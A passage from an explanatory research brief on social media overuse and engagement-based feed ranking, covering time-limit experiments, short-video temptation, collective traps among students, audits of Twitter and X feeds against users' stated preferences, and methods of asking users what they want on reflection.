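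Using less made people feel only slightly better. The payment raised an index of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another, or about 0.2 points on the index's scale of −7 to 7. The limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, and even the payment's effect on the index is only borderline significant after correction for testing several outcomes. Allcott and colleagues note that this effect is still 25 to 40% of the typical effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy. It was measured after only a few weeks of lighter use, so we can't infer much from it about the effect of a year.

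The brief also estimates the monetary loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is close to what people would pay for the limits. Across American users, the loss is about $20 billion a year. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. People can therefore use a product more than they would like and still benefit overall. They spend many unwanted minutes on it, but most of those minutes do little harm individually.

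These results come from adult Android users, with an average age of 34, early in the pandemic. The participants chose to take part and were not typical of the country, though reweighting the sample to resemble the national population raises the estimate slightly, to 52 minutes. The study has no data on anyone under 18. It also did not include TikTok among its six apps, and according to the brief, short-video feeds have grown enormously since 2020.

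### How hard a limit should be to override

People may abandon a limit they can never lift, because it may block them when they have a good reason to continue, but a limit they can lift with a tap does little. To test this trade-off, the researchers randomly gave people in the limit group one of five versions of the feature. One version let them extend a limit immediately, three made them wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the last did not let them extend it at all that day.

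Suppose someone with the two-minute version sets a 30-minute limit on Instagram. When the time is up, the app closes and asks whether they want more. If they say yes, they have to wait two minutes. They are then deciding about the near future instead of the present, so if temptation fades quickly, their choice should be closer to what they would have planned. Someone who needs Instagram to find the address of a party can still look it up.

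The three economists are analysing the five versions with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, and had not released the results when the brief came out. Apple's and Google's built-in tools mostly let users override a limit immediately, and the brief describes the right amount of friction as an open question. The right amount depends on how long a temptation lasts, which a study of short videos has tried to measure.

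### Short videos and small decisions

Bao (2026), in *Just One More Clip*, studied 11,512 American users of an app that shows drama series in one-minute episodes. The most popular series has 80 episodes, and after some free ones, viewers had to buy tokens to continue. A $4.99 pack unlocked about 8 episodes and a $29.99 pack about 82, at a little over half the price per episode. Anyone who planned to watch to the end should have bought the big pack, so the pack viewers chose suggests how much they meant to watch. By this measure, paying users watched 82.1% more than they intended, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). In an earlier draft, Bao (2025) estimated the excess at 23 episodes and the overspending at $5.51.

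Bao's explanation is that a temptation outlasts a short video. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each minute of viewing is worth −0.4 to someone by their own considered standards, and that temptation adds 1 to the apparent value of each of the next 11 minutes. A one-minute episode looks worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so they watch it, and the next one looks just as good. A 40-minute episode looks worth 11 − 16 = −5, so they turn it down. The content is equally poor in both cases, but the temptation lasts through the whole of each short episode and only the first 11 minutes of the long one.

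Bao estimates that temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average. If that holds for other apps, a two-minute delay before extending a limit may be too short for many people. In simulations for the drama app, a compulsory five-minute break at each purchase was worth $0.18 per user, compared with $0.05 for a one-minute break and $0.46 for removing the smallest pack.

The 82.1% figure needs careful interpretation, because a sensible viewer might buy a small pack to find out whether the series is any good. Bao tests this by calculating what would have happened if everyone who bought their first small pack in a given range of episodes had bought the next size up. They would have saved money on average between episodes 40 and 70, but lost money before and after. Small first purchases in that range therefore look like lapses, while earlier ones seem to have been reasonable caution. The estimated length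 of temptation also rose from 6.6 minutes to 11.2 between drafts. Bao's extension of the results to TikTok, which the slides label a "fun exercise", is only a rough guess, because episodes of a serial drama end on cliffhangers and the unrelated clips in a feed do not.

Other evidence supports this but doesn't establish how large the problem is. Allcott and colleagues cite a smaller experiment by Hoong (2021) that also compared ideal, predicted and actual use and found signs of substantial self-control problems. In a survey of college students, described in the University of Kansas' *Students with lower self-control tend to procrastinate with short-form video*, putting off work by watching short videos was associated with worse sleep and higher stress, but not with lower grades. The survey measured only associations, so stress and tiredness may have led students to watch more videos.

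### Using a platform you wish did not exist

People can also use a platform more than they would like without any lapse of self-control. Suppose a student would be happiest if nobody used Instagram, and score that outcome 0. If everyone else uses it and the student doesn't, they miss invitations and jokes, which scores −5. If they join too, the outcome scores −2. They will join, and are right to given what everyone else is doing, even though they would prefer that Instagram disappeared.

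Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money students would need in order to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, under different assumptions about what other students would do. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they might later receive a real offer, at a random price, if their answers showed they would accept it. The averages for current users, from the team's policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026), were:

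| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student, when others have also been offered money to do so | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students at the university, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The sign changes in the last row, where the same people who wanted $55 to leave TikTok on their own would pay $24 for everyone to leave together. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. Among users who wanted their platform gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

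If weak self-control explained these students' answers, they would want a limit on only their own use. Allcott and colleagues' participants would pay for such a limit, but these students wanted money to accept one. They were also choosing for the next four weeks, so the temptation to watch the next video can explain little of their answer. A time limit doesn't help someone in this position, because leaving while others stay takes them from −2 to −5. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) state in an earlier version of their paper that the trap can arise among people with full self-control. The two problems can still make each other worse, since one person's overuse makes it harder for their friends to stay away.

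The students might have been expressing a general dislike of big technology companies or of everyone staring at phones, so the researchers asked them the same questions about map apps, which have no social side. They wanted to keep the map apps. Students may also have doubted that a campus-wide shutdown would happen. In the 2023 version, they put the chance at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

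The result is less certain for a permanent shutdown than for a month's break. When the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with the 60% who put a negative value on the four weeks. Perhaps many students would enjoy a month off together but want TikTok back afterward. For Instagram, the direct question gave a higher figure than the valuation did, at 57%. College students also live unusually close to the people whose activities they fear missing, so the trap may be weaker for other adults.

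This is a separate reason to distrust engagement as a ranking target, and better ranking can only partly address it. A feed could show each student exactly the posts they would choose on reflection, given that their friends are on the platform, and they might still wish the platform didn't exist. The dollar values that economists usually put on social media have the same weakness as engagement, because they come from asking people how much money they would need to leave while everybody else stays.

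### Is it addiction?

Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem, and the 2020 experiment found addiction in that sense. Clinicians' criteria are stricter, and Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* lists the usual signs as difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal symptoms, and continued use despite harm. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction.

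The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that the word "addiction" is both inaccurate and harmful for most users. In their 2025 study of 1,204 American adults who use Instagram, 18% agreed at least partly that they were addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms of possible addiction. Anderson and Wood think the news media may be partly responsible for the difference. Over three years, they counted 4,383 American articles that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit", according to Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction*. Their study also included an experiment on the label's effects. People who thought of their use as an addiction blamed both themselves and the platform more for it, according to a 2025 Nature Asia release.

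The 2% and 31% figures are compatible because the first is the share of people with clinical symptoms and the second is the share of minutes beyond what people would have planned. Many people can exceed their plans by half an hour a day without being ill. But the critics have a point that some surveys measure addiction loosely. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of "moderate addiction". The most common sign was checking the phone on waking, which over 70% did, and many of them also use the phone as an alarm clock.

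The choice of word matters because different words suggest different remedies. If overuse is mostly habit, changing the cues that set it off, such as notifications or an icon on the home screen, may reduce it more than telling people they have an illness. "Unplanned use" would be a more accurate name for what the experiment measured.

### What total minutes leave out

A platform cannot use the experiment or its model to decide which posts to show. The tracking app recorded that Facebook was open, but not whether the person was reading about a cousin's wedding or watching strangers argue. The limits also closed the whole app rather than blocking particular posts.

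A user might spend 150 minutes a day on a feed but prefer to spend 100. They may find every post fine but stay too long, in which case cutting any 50 minutes would help. They would then need a better stopping point, and reordering the posts would achieve little. Or they may want to drop 50 minutes of quarrels and keep everything else, in which case the ranking is the problem. The total is the same in both cases, and the time limit they set might well be too.

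Cutting time spent on the feed is therefore a poor ranking target. A platform could meet it by making the feed dull, which would remove wanted and unwanted use alike. Allcott and colleagues would call a feature addictive, rather than just engaging, if people would choose in advance not to have it. Applying that test to a ranking means finding out which posts people want and comparing them with the posts their feeds show.

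## Comparing what feeds show with what users say they want

An audit can show which posts in a feed its users say they want, and it doesn't require access to the platform's code. Researchers collect the posts the feed shows someone, ask that person about each one, and compare the answers with those for posts another feed would have shown.

### How to audit a feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, that has a good design to copy. In February 2023, 806 participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed. The extension covered the page while it worked so that nobody read the tweets before the survey. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed.

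An extension records only what people open in a browser, so this method misses feeds in phone apps. It also misses most of the posts the platform could have shown. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, calls the full database of candidate posts the "inventory". A platform auditing its own feed has access to the whole inventory, and it should ask users about some posts from far down the ranking, because the ones they most want may never reach the top ten.

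Finding a gap between what feeds show and what users want requires asking users as well as collecting posts. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), a British think tank's analysis of the top four posts in people's feeds on five platforms, found that 18% of those posts came from people the user knew. That share may be far too low for someone who wants news of their friends, but fine for the many people who open TikTok to watch strangers.

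The researchers also need another feed as a baseline. If someone's feed is full of angry posts, the ranking may have put them there, or the user may follow angry people. A reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, helps separate these explanations. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the user might prefer the angrier posts from those accounts and have no way to ask for only those. Milli and colleagues therefore also asked users about each tweet.

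Different baselines answer different questions:

| Baseline | What a difference shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | How ranking changes what the user's own follows would bring | Earlier rankings influenced whom the user follows |
| All recent posts from followed accounts | Which kinds of post the ranking promotes | Leaves out posts from strangers |
| The same posts in random order | Whether the ranking does better or worse than chance | Nobody uses a random feed |
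| The posts the user rated highest | How far the feed is from the user's stated preferences | Always wins on ratings, since they determine its order |

Milli and colleagues mixed the tweets from both feeds in random order for people to rate. The main question was "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like [this one]?", and people could answer yes, no or indifferent. They also reported what emotions the tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether it was political.

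A yes counts as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1. If someone gives the ten ranked tweets five yeses and two noes, their average is 0.3. If they give the ten chronological tweets four yeses and two noes, their average is 0.2, a difference of 0.1 in favor of the ranked feed. The researchers average this difference over all participants and divide it by the standard deviation (SD) of people's averages for the chronological feed. If the average difference were 0.1 and the SD were 0.4, the effect would be 0.25 SD.

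### What Twitter's ranking promoted in 2023

These are the main results for the engagement-ranked feed, compared with the chronological one:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
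| Reader wants tweets like this: all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this: political tweets | −0.18 SD |

If anger in chronological feeds follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 SD would make a typical feed angrier than about 68% of chronological feeds. The comparison probably understates how much the feeds differed in the tweets they didn't share, because tweets that appeared in both feeds can't contribute to any difference. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that an average of 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both.

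The figure for hostility is harder to interpret because the team counted every non-political tweet as having none. A feed could therefore score higher by showing more political tweets, even if those tweets were no more hostile. But the ranking seems to have picked angrier political tweets too. Among political tweets alone, the anger they expressed was 0.75 SD higher in the ranked feed.

People wanted the ranked feed's tweets very slightly more than the chronological feed's, and they disliked only its choice of political tweets. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether people come back. It made them happier but also angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent longer on the ranked feed. So ranking for engagement increased time spent while hardly improving the ratings, much like the moreish feeds in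 Raghavan and co-authors' model. The audit did not measure self-control, though, so it can't confirm that a lack of self-control is the reason.

About 77% of the participants leaned left, and 53% were under 35. The political skew is less of a concern because partisanship and hostility increased for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The exact figures still describe only Twitter's feed in one month of 2023. They may also understate the effect of ranking over time, because people learn to write tweets that the ranking promotes, and those tweets then fill the chronological feed too.

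### A feed rebuilt from people's answers

Milli and colleagues next built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest, breaking ties at random. Each person had rated about 18 different tweets, so the new feed left out only about eight of them.

The rebuilt feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of that reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

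Ranking for stated preferences might therefore give people more politics they already agree with. The size of this drawback is uncertain, because engagement ranking had picked about half of the available tweets, which may have left few polite tweets from opponents that users might welcome. Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan found the opposite pattern for race and religion on Facebook. There, ranking by engagement favoured people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case more reflection won't remove it.

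There may be a fairly easy remedy. With only three possible answers, many tweets tie, so the rule for breaking ties has a large effect on the feed. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed had much less hostility and did not show people more of their own side. A platform that follows its users' answers can therefore still pursue another goal to some extent through how it breaks ties.

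### Personal values and the X feed

The Twitter survey took people about half an hour, which makes it hard to ask about many posts. Researchers can instead ask people once about their values and have a language model judge which values each post expresses. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used this method with a nationally representative sample of 715 Americans who used X in September and October 2024.

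They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. They ordered the values by importance to each person, then compared that order with two others, one based on how often posts from accounts the person followed expressed each value and the other on how much the "For You" ranking promoted posts that expressed it. A rank correlation of 1 means two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

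People's values had a correlation of 0.302 with the posts from accounts they followed, and −0.150 with what the ranking promoted from among those posts. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking slightly favored posts that matched those values less. The negative correlation is weak, so the ranking was closer to being unrelated to people's values than opposed to them. Participants thought the feed slightly favored posts that matched their values.

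The correlation with promotion was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. A replication found −0.199 for Democrats and a slightly positive 0.037 for Republicans. The evidence for a party difference is therefore stronger than the evidence that the feed conflicts with Republicans' values.

This result covers only posts from accounts that users follow, though the For You feed also shows posts from accounts they don't follow. Epstein and colleagues also appear to estimate one pattern of promotion for the whole sample rather than one for each person. The ranking tended to promote posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demote posts about caring, dependability and nature. If Republicans care more about the promoted values, the correlations would differ by party even if X treated everyone's feed the same way.

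### Why replies might mislead the ranking

To find out why the ranking leaned away from people's values, the researchers looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after installing the extension. The correlations here are between people's own values and the values in the posts they responded to:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
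| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts to argue with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but Epstein and colleagues put the weight of a predicted reply in X's 2023 code at up to 27 times that of a like, and figures from CSMaP imply twice that. Even at 27 times, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight in this sample if all the other actions had been likes. A Democrat who argues with a post they hate could therefore be shown more posts like it, and arguing with those could bring more.

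This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The data include 961 actions by 149 people, so if the 6.8% refers to those actions, only about 65 were replies. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch. Stanford University's own account, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, goes further than the paper and describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, however, likes and reposts made up over 90% of the actions and fitted people's values fairly well.

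X did not reply to 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded in a post that gives the explanation some support. He confirmed that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke people into responding, but said it was "no longer true" that the ranking favoured replies in this way. The month before, X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and Bier credited this with cutting ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the 2024 results no longer describe X's feed, and the company fixed much of the problem by changing one weight. An independent audit of the new feed could check this.

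Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around people's values could turn into echo chambers, a drawback similar to the one Milli and colleagues found. His team has an interest in whether such feeds work well, because its paper *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for building them.

### Young adults design a news feed

Kim and colleagues found less sign of an echo chamber, though they used a quite different task. In late 2024, they gave young American adults one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but had not engaged with such posts significantly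 more in the mock feed.

The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. Of the 38 eligible people, 34 had a gap. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 per post, so a single idle click on a post of below-average interest could count as a gap. The result therefore does not show that nine in ten young adults have a serious inner conflict.

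Twenty of those with a gap then took part in an interview. Each chose one of three fictional young people, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and arranged a news feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. They were also about as politically mixed as the engagement feed.

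This doesn't show that ranking for stated preferences avoids echo chambers. The researchers deliberately included posts from across the political spectrum, and 30% of the participants were independents. More importantly, Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see, while these participants decided what someone else's feed ought to contain. Many people who don't want to read anything from the other party might still think that a good news feed includes it. A platform that asks users what other people's feeds ought to contain may get more balanced feeds, but its users may like them less.

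The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, so some of the gap arose because individual participants disagreed with the crowd. A personalised feed might have come closer to what participants chose.

### A general preference for chronological feeds

When asked about feeds in general, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds, 44% to 38%. The head of Instagram also prefers the algorithm, according to Schoon's *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'* (2026), which appeared as Australia was planning to let users opt out of algorithmic feeds.

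The overall result conflicts with the Twitter audit, where people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, even though both are stated preferences. People may like the idea of a feed they understand and that nobody is manipulating, even if it shows them slightly duller posts. They may also be reacting to the word "algorithm", or remembering the worst posts they have seen. An audit with shuffled tweets removes those influences, but it also doesn't measure control and predictability, which people may reasonably care about.

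The heavy users' answers have several possible explanations, which a single poll can't separate. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered the poll on 30 August, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. It is equally possible that people who like algorithmic feeds spend more time on them. Age may matter too, since Sky TG24 reports that it is strongly linked to the preference for chronological order, and young people tend to use social media more.

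People who prefer the algorithm aren't necessarily content with how they use it. In Britain, 67% of people who spend at least three hours a day on social media want to cut down, compared with 46% of all users, according to YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies*. The two polls covered different countries, but the answers are compatible, because someone can like the posts and still spend too long on them.

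### What an audit cannot show

Some participants may have chosen ratings that made them look good. Designing a feed for a fictional person was one attempt to reduce this bias, and researchers can also correct for it in surveys. The bias probably doesn't explain all of the Twitter results. Someone trying to impress the researchers would presumably have claimed to want more tweets from their political opponents, but overall, participants said they wanted fewer.

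The answers are also ambiguous. A person who doesn't want "tweets like this" may object to the author, the subject or the tone, and a platform that guesses wrong could remove a topic they care about. Participants rated each tweet separately, so the audit can't show whether they would have enjoyed a whole session of the rebuilt feed or come back the next day.

A gap in ratings doesn't establish that a feed harms people. People reported feeling worse about their political opponents immediately after reading a tweet, but the feeling may have soon faded. Milli and colleagues note that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between parties over up to three months. But a 2023 experiment with 4,965 X users, summarised by Nature Asia, found political effects that persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. To find out whether a feed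 does lasting damage, researchers have to change what people see and follow them long enough to measure the result.

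## Asking people what they want on reflection

The Twitter audit depended on one question, whether people wanted to be shown tweets like the one in front of them. A different question, or the same one asked a day later, might have produced a different feed. Anyone who surveys a feed's users has to choose what to ask them to rate, when to ask and how to word the question. They also have to decide how far to trust the answers, since few users respond and those who do may not be typical.

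### What people rate

The simplest approach is to ask about a single post, as five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already did. Ranking systems score posts, so they can easily use a rating of a post, but the rating reveals little about the reason for it. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards show may like the singer, the show or the dress. A follow-up question helps identify the reason. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe a TikTok survey that asks whether a video is suitable for the app. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" sees a second page of possible reasons, such as that the video is hateful, disgusting or spam.

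Questions about a whole session can pick up problems that no single post has. Ten good videos on the same subject, for example, may be dull to watch in a row. YouTube has asked people what they experienced on its homepage that day, with options including too many clickbait videos and too few from new topics. A platform can also ask how satisfied people are with the product as a whole, but those answers barely change when the ranking does. An internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

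These questions only cover what the platform chose to show, so a user whose feed never includes astronomy never gets to rate it. Users can avoid this limit by naming a topic they want more of, declaring the values they care about, or describing a whole feed in words. A language model usually then decides which posts fit the request, and users can't tell its mistakes from the effects of a badly chosen preference.

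### When they rate it

Asking people before they use the feed keeps temptation from affecting their answers, much as setting a time limit the day before does. But they then have to imagine posts they haven't seen. Most in-feed surveys instead ask just after a video, when people know what they are rating but may still feel tempted. If temptation lasts about 11 minutes, as Bao estimated for the drama app, users are still tempted when a survey appears at the end of a video.

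Some platforms ask about the last session at the start of the next one. This gives people time to regret it, but it misses everyone who was annoyed enough not to come back. After several days, people have forgotten most individual posts, so a late question works better for a session or a topic than for a single post.

### Four ways to word the question

Every day, Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale of 1 to 5. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), when the company's earlier rules for inferring interests marked a video as a match, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. So even this modest question adds a lot to what Facebook can learn from behaviour.

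It is still some way from a reflective preference. A person can be truly interested in celebrity feuds and wish they spent less time on them. Here is how it compares with three other wordings:

| Wording | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "This matches my interests" | Fit with the user's tastes | Whether they want to spend time on those tastes |
| "This was worth my time" | Value compared with its cost in time | How worthwhile it was, since most posts pass |
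| "I want more of this" | A wish about the future feed | How much more, and instead of what |
| "My ideal self would choose this" | Goals and standards | The rest and silliness a sensible person also wants |

The last wording comes closest in content because it's the only one that prompts people to think about their goals, but it also invites them to describe someone more admirable than themselves. "Worth my time" is a good second choice if the scale has several favourable options. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely give less than a 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, and that "worth your time" does not separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. This may be why a 2018 YouTube survey had one unfavourable option, "not good", and four favourable ones, which ranged from "good" to "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

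"I want more of this" is the easiest answer to act on, but it depends on what the feed already contains. Someone who loves cooking videos and already sees twenty a day may well say no to more. Kim and colleagues' ten coins avoid this problem because people have to give up one kind of post to get more of another. A platform could do the same by asking how many of the next twenty videos should be like this one.

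Several workshop participants had found that small changes in wording produced significantly different answers, as between "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", or between asking whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry. A platform can therefore choose the wording that gets the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. There may be nothing wrong with demoting misinformation, but a question picked for that purpose is poor evidence of what users want. It is safer to settle the wording before finding out which posts it would demote.

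### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran a large test of the "ideal" wording in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. The team first showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles. People rated on a 100-point scale how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The team then trained two models that used people's read-now and save-for-later ratings of 42 articles to predict their ratings of the other ten. One model predicted the "actual" ratings and the other predicted the "ideal" ratings.

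In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 posts and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. About a third, chosen at random, got the article that the first model predicted they would most actually want to read. Others got the second model's pick, and the rest got a random article. Participants could choose between the recommended article and a random one from the ten, but they all had to read the recommended one whatever they chose, so that the researchers could compare their reactions.

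The two models often picked the same article for a person. The main comparison therefore covers the 2,504 people for whom they disagreed:

| Outcome | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected it to make them better off (out of 7) | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
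| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were more likely to pick the "actual" article and enjoyed it more, but they thought the "ideal" one did them more good. For example, the "ideal" model tended to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model tended to recommend a paternity scandal. The gap between the two articles in how much better off people felt was about 0.7 points both before and after reading, so reading did little to change people's minds.

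The ratings from the first stage help explain the result. Among people for whom the two models would have picked different articles, the "ideal" pick scored about 15 points higher than the "actual" pick on what they ideally wanted, and only about 4 points lower on what they actually wanted. But the researchers had chosen the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely, so the same change might have less effect in an ordinary feed.

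Part of the result could be due to people describing themselves flatteringly. Someone who wants to seem sensible will say they would ideally read about pensions, and later that reading about pensions was time well spent. If many people did this, their stated ideals would look much the same, and there is some evidence that they do. Recommending everyone the single article with the highest average "ideal" rating scored 65 points, and personalising the picks raised this only to 68. For "actual" ratings, personalising raised the score from 52 to 59. But people may also share ideals because some articles are more useful than others.

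On the other hand, people admitted to enjoying the "ideal" articles less, which they wouldn't have done if they were only trying to please the researchers. The money is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had to pay. And in the one choice that seemed to have consequences, 60% of the "ideal" group preferred a random article. That could reflect temptation or what they really wanted. Having people choose today what they will read tomorrow would help to distinguish the two, because the choice would have consequences without the immediate temptation.

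The experiment covered one article per person. It asked whether people intended to use the service again, but did not track whether they did or whether their finances improved. It does show that the two wordings lead to different recommendations, and that people judge those recommendations differently.

### Helping people work out an answer

People may answer honestly without thinking. They often believe they understand their own preferences in detail until someone asks them to explain them. A survey team can look for signs that people aren't thinking, such as giving every post the same rating, answering within a second, or changing their answer when the question is repeated, but it is better to get people to think before they answer.

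Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 Americans to describe in their own words a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them, asking one question at a time about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post, and giving examples. A person who wanted jokes might have to decide how sharp the sarcasm could get. The other half got written advice to consider much the same things, then described their feed again. A ranking system built one feed of Bluesky posts from each person's first description and another from their second, and the person compared the two.

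Of those asked specific questions in an interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the one from their first description and 23% were neutral. Those who got only written advice on what to think about split about evenly, so the advice did not help. The interview helped most when people had left their particular tastes out of the first description.

Some of the gain may have come from the language model rather than from reflection, because the model wrote the final description after the interview. It turned one participant's two-sentence request for unbiased news into a long set of rules that favored links to sources and marked down capital letters, clickbait and partisan slogans. Many people would like a feed with those rules even without reflecting on what they wanted. The participants also compared the interview feed with their own first attempt, rather than with a platform's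 usual ranking, in one sitting of about 40 minutes. Few users will sit through that for every feed, and what they want may change the next month.

### Asking again during browsing

Barua and colleagues designed Compass to ask users for much less at a time, but to keep asking. It works inside YouTube Shorts on a computer, where users write preferences such as "see more scientific fun facts" or "avoid video games". When it is unclear whether a video fits a preference, Compass asks the user in the feed. If someone dislikes a gaming clip after watching several, Compass suggests a new preference to avoid gaming videos. In the background, it searches for wanted videos, then plays and likes them so that YouTube recommends more of them. It can also insert wanted videos directly into the feed and hide unwanted ones.

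In the 10-day field study, 15 participants each did up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a version without the prompts, where they had to open a separate page to change a preference or steer the feed again. Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.50 times each. The other group averaged 0.14 times, because only one person made a change, and only once. Another participant in that group forgot the tool was there, calling it "out of sight, out of mind."

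Wanted content also made up more of Compass users' feeds (49.3% of videos, compared with 20.3%) and more of their viewing time (58.7%, compared with 21.0%).

These differences are large, but the study doesn't establish that Compass uncovered what people want on reflection. In 76 of the 92 refinements, people marked a video as a good or bad example of a preference, which involves little more reflection than a "like". Only ten refinements changed the wording. The preferences were mostly topics that had just come up, such as "Beatles History". People wrote little about the pace of the feed or how long they wanted to watch, where self-control problems are most likely to show.

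"Wanted" was also measured by a program that compared a description of each video with the preferences people had written, not by participants' own ratings of the videos. Compass chooses videos in much the same way, so mistakes common to both would count in its favour. Compass also steered YouTube in the background about 21.5 times per person, compared with 5.9 times in the other group, and the better match could come mainly from this extra steering. A comparison group with the same background steering but no questions would separate the effect of the steering from the effect of the questions.

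Compass users felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They also gave higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and for time well spent, but those differences could easily be chance. The researchers recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth, and nearly all were aged 18 to 24. Each group was so small that one unusual person could noticeably move its average. Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than definitive. The most believable finding is that people seldom revisit a settings page but will answer a quick question in the feed.

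### Declaring values instead of topics

Values are more general than topics, so people should need to update them less often. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tried two ways of eliciting them, both based on Schwartz's 19 values. One was an established questionnaire with 57 items. The other was a set of 19 sliders, each running from −1 (show me less of this) to 1 (show me more). A language model scores every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the post's place in the feed depends on

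score = Σ (slider setting × value score)

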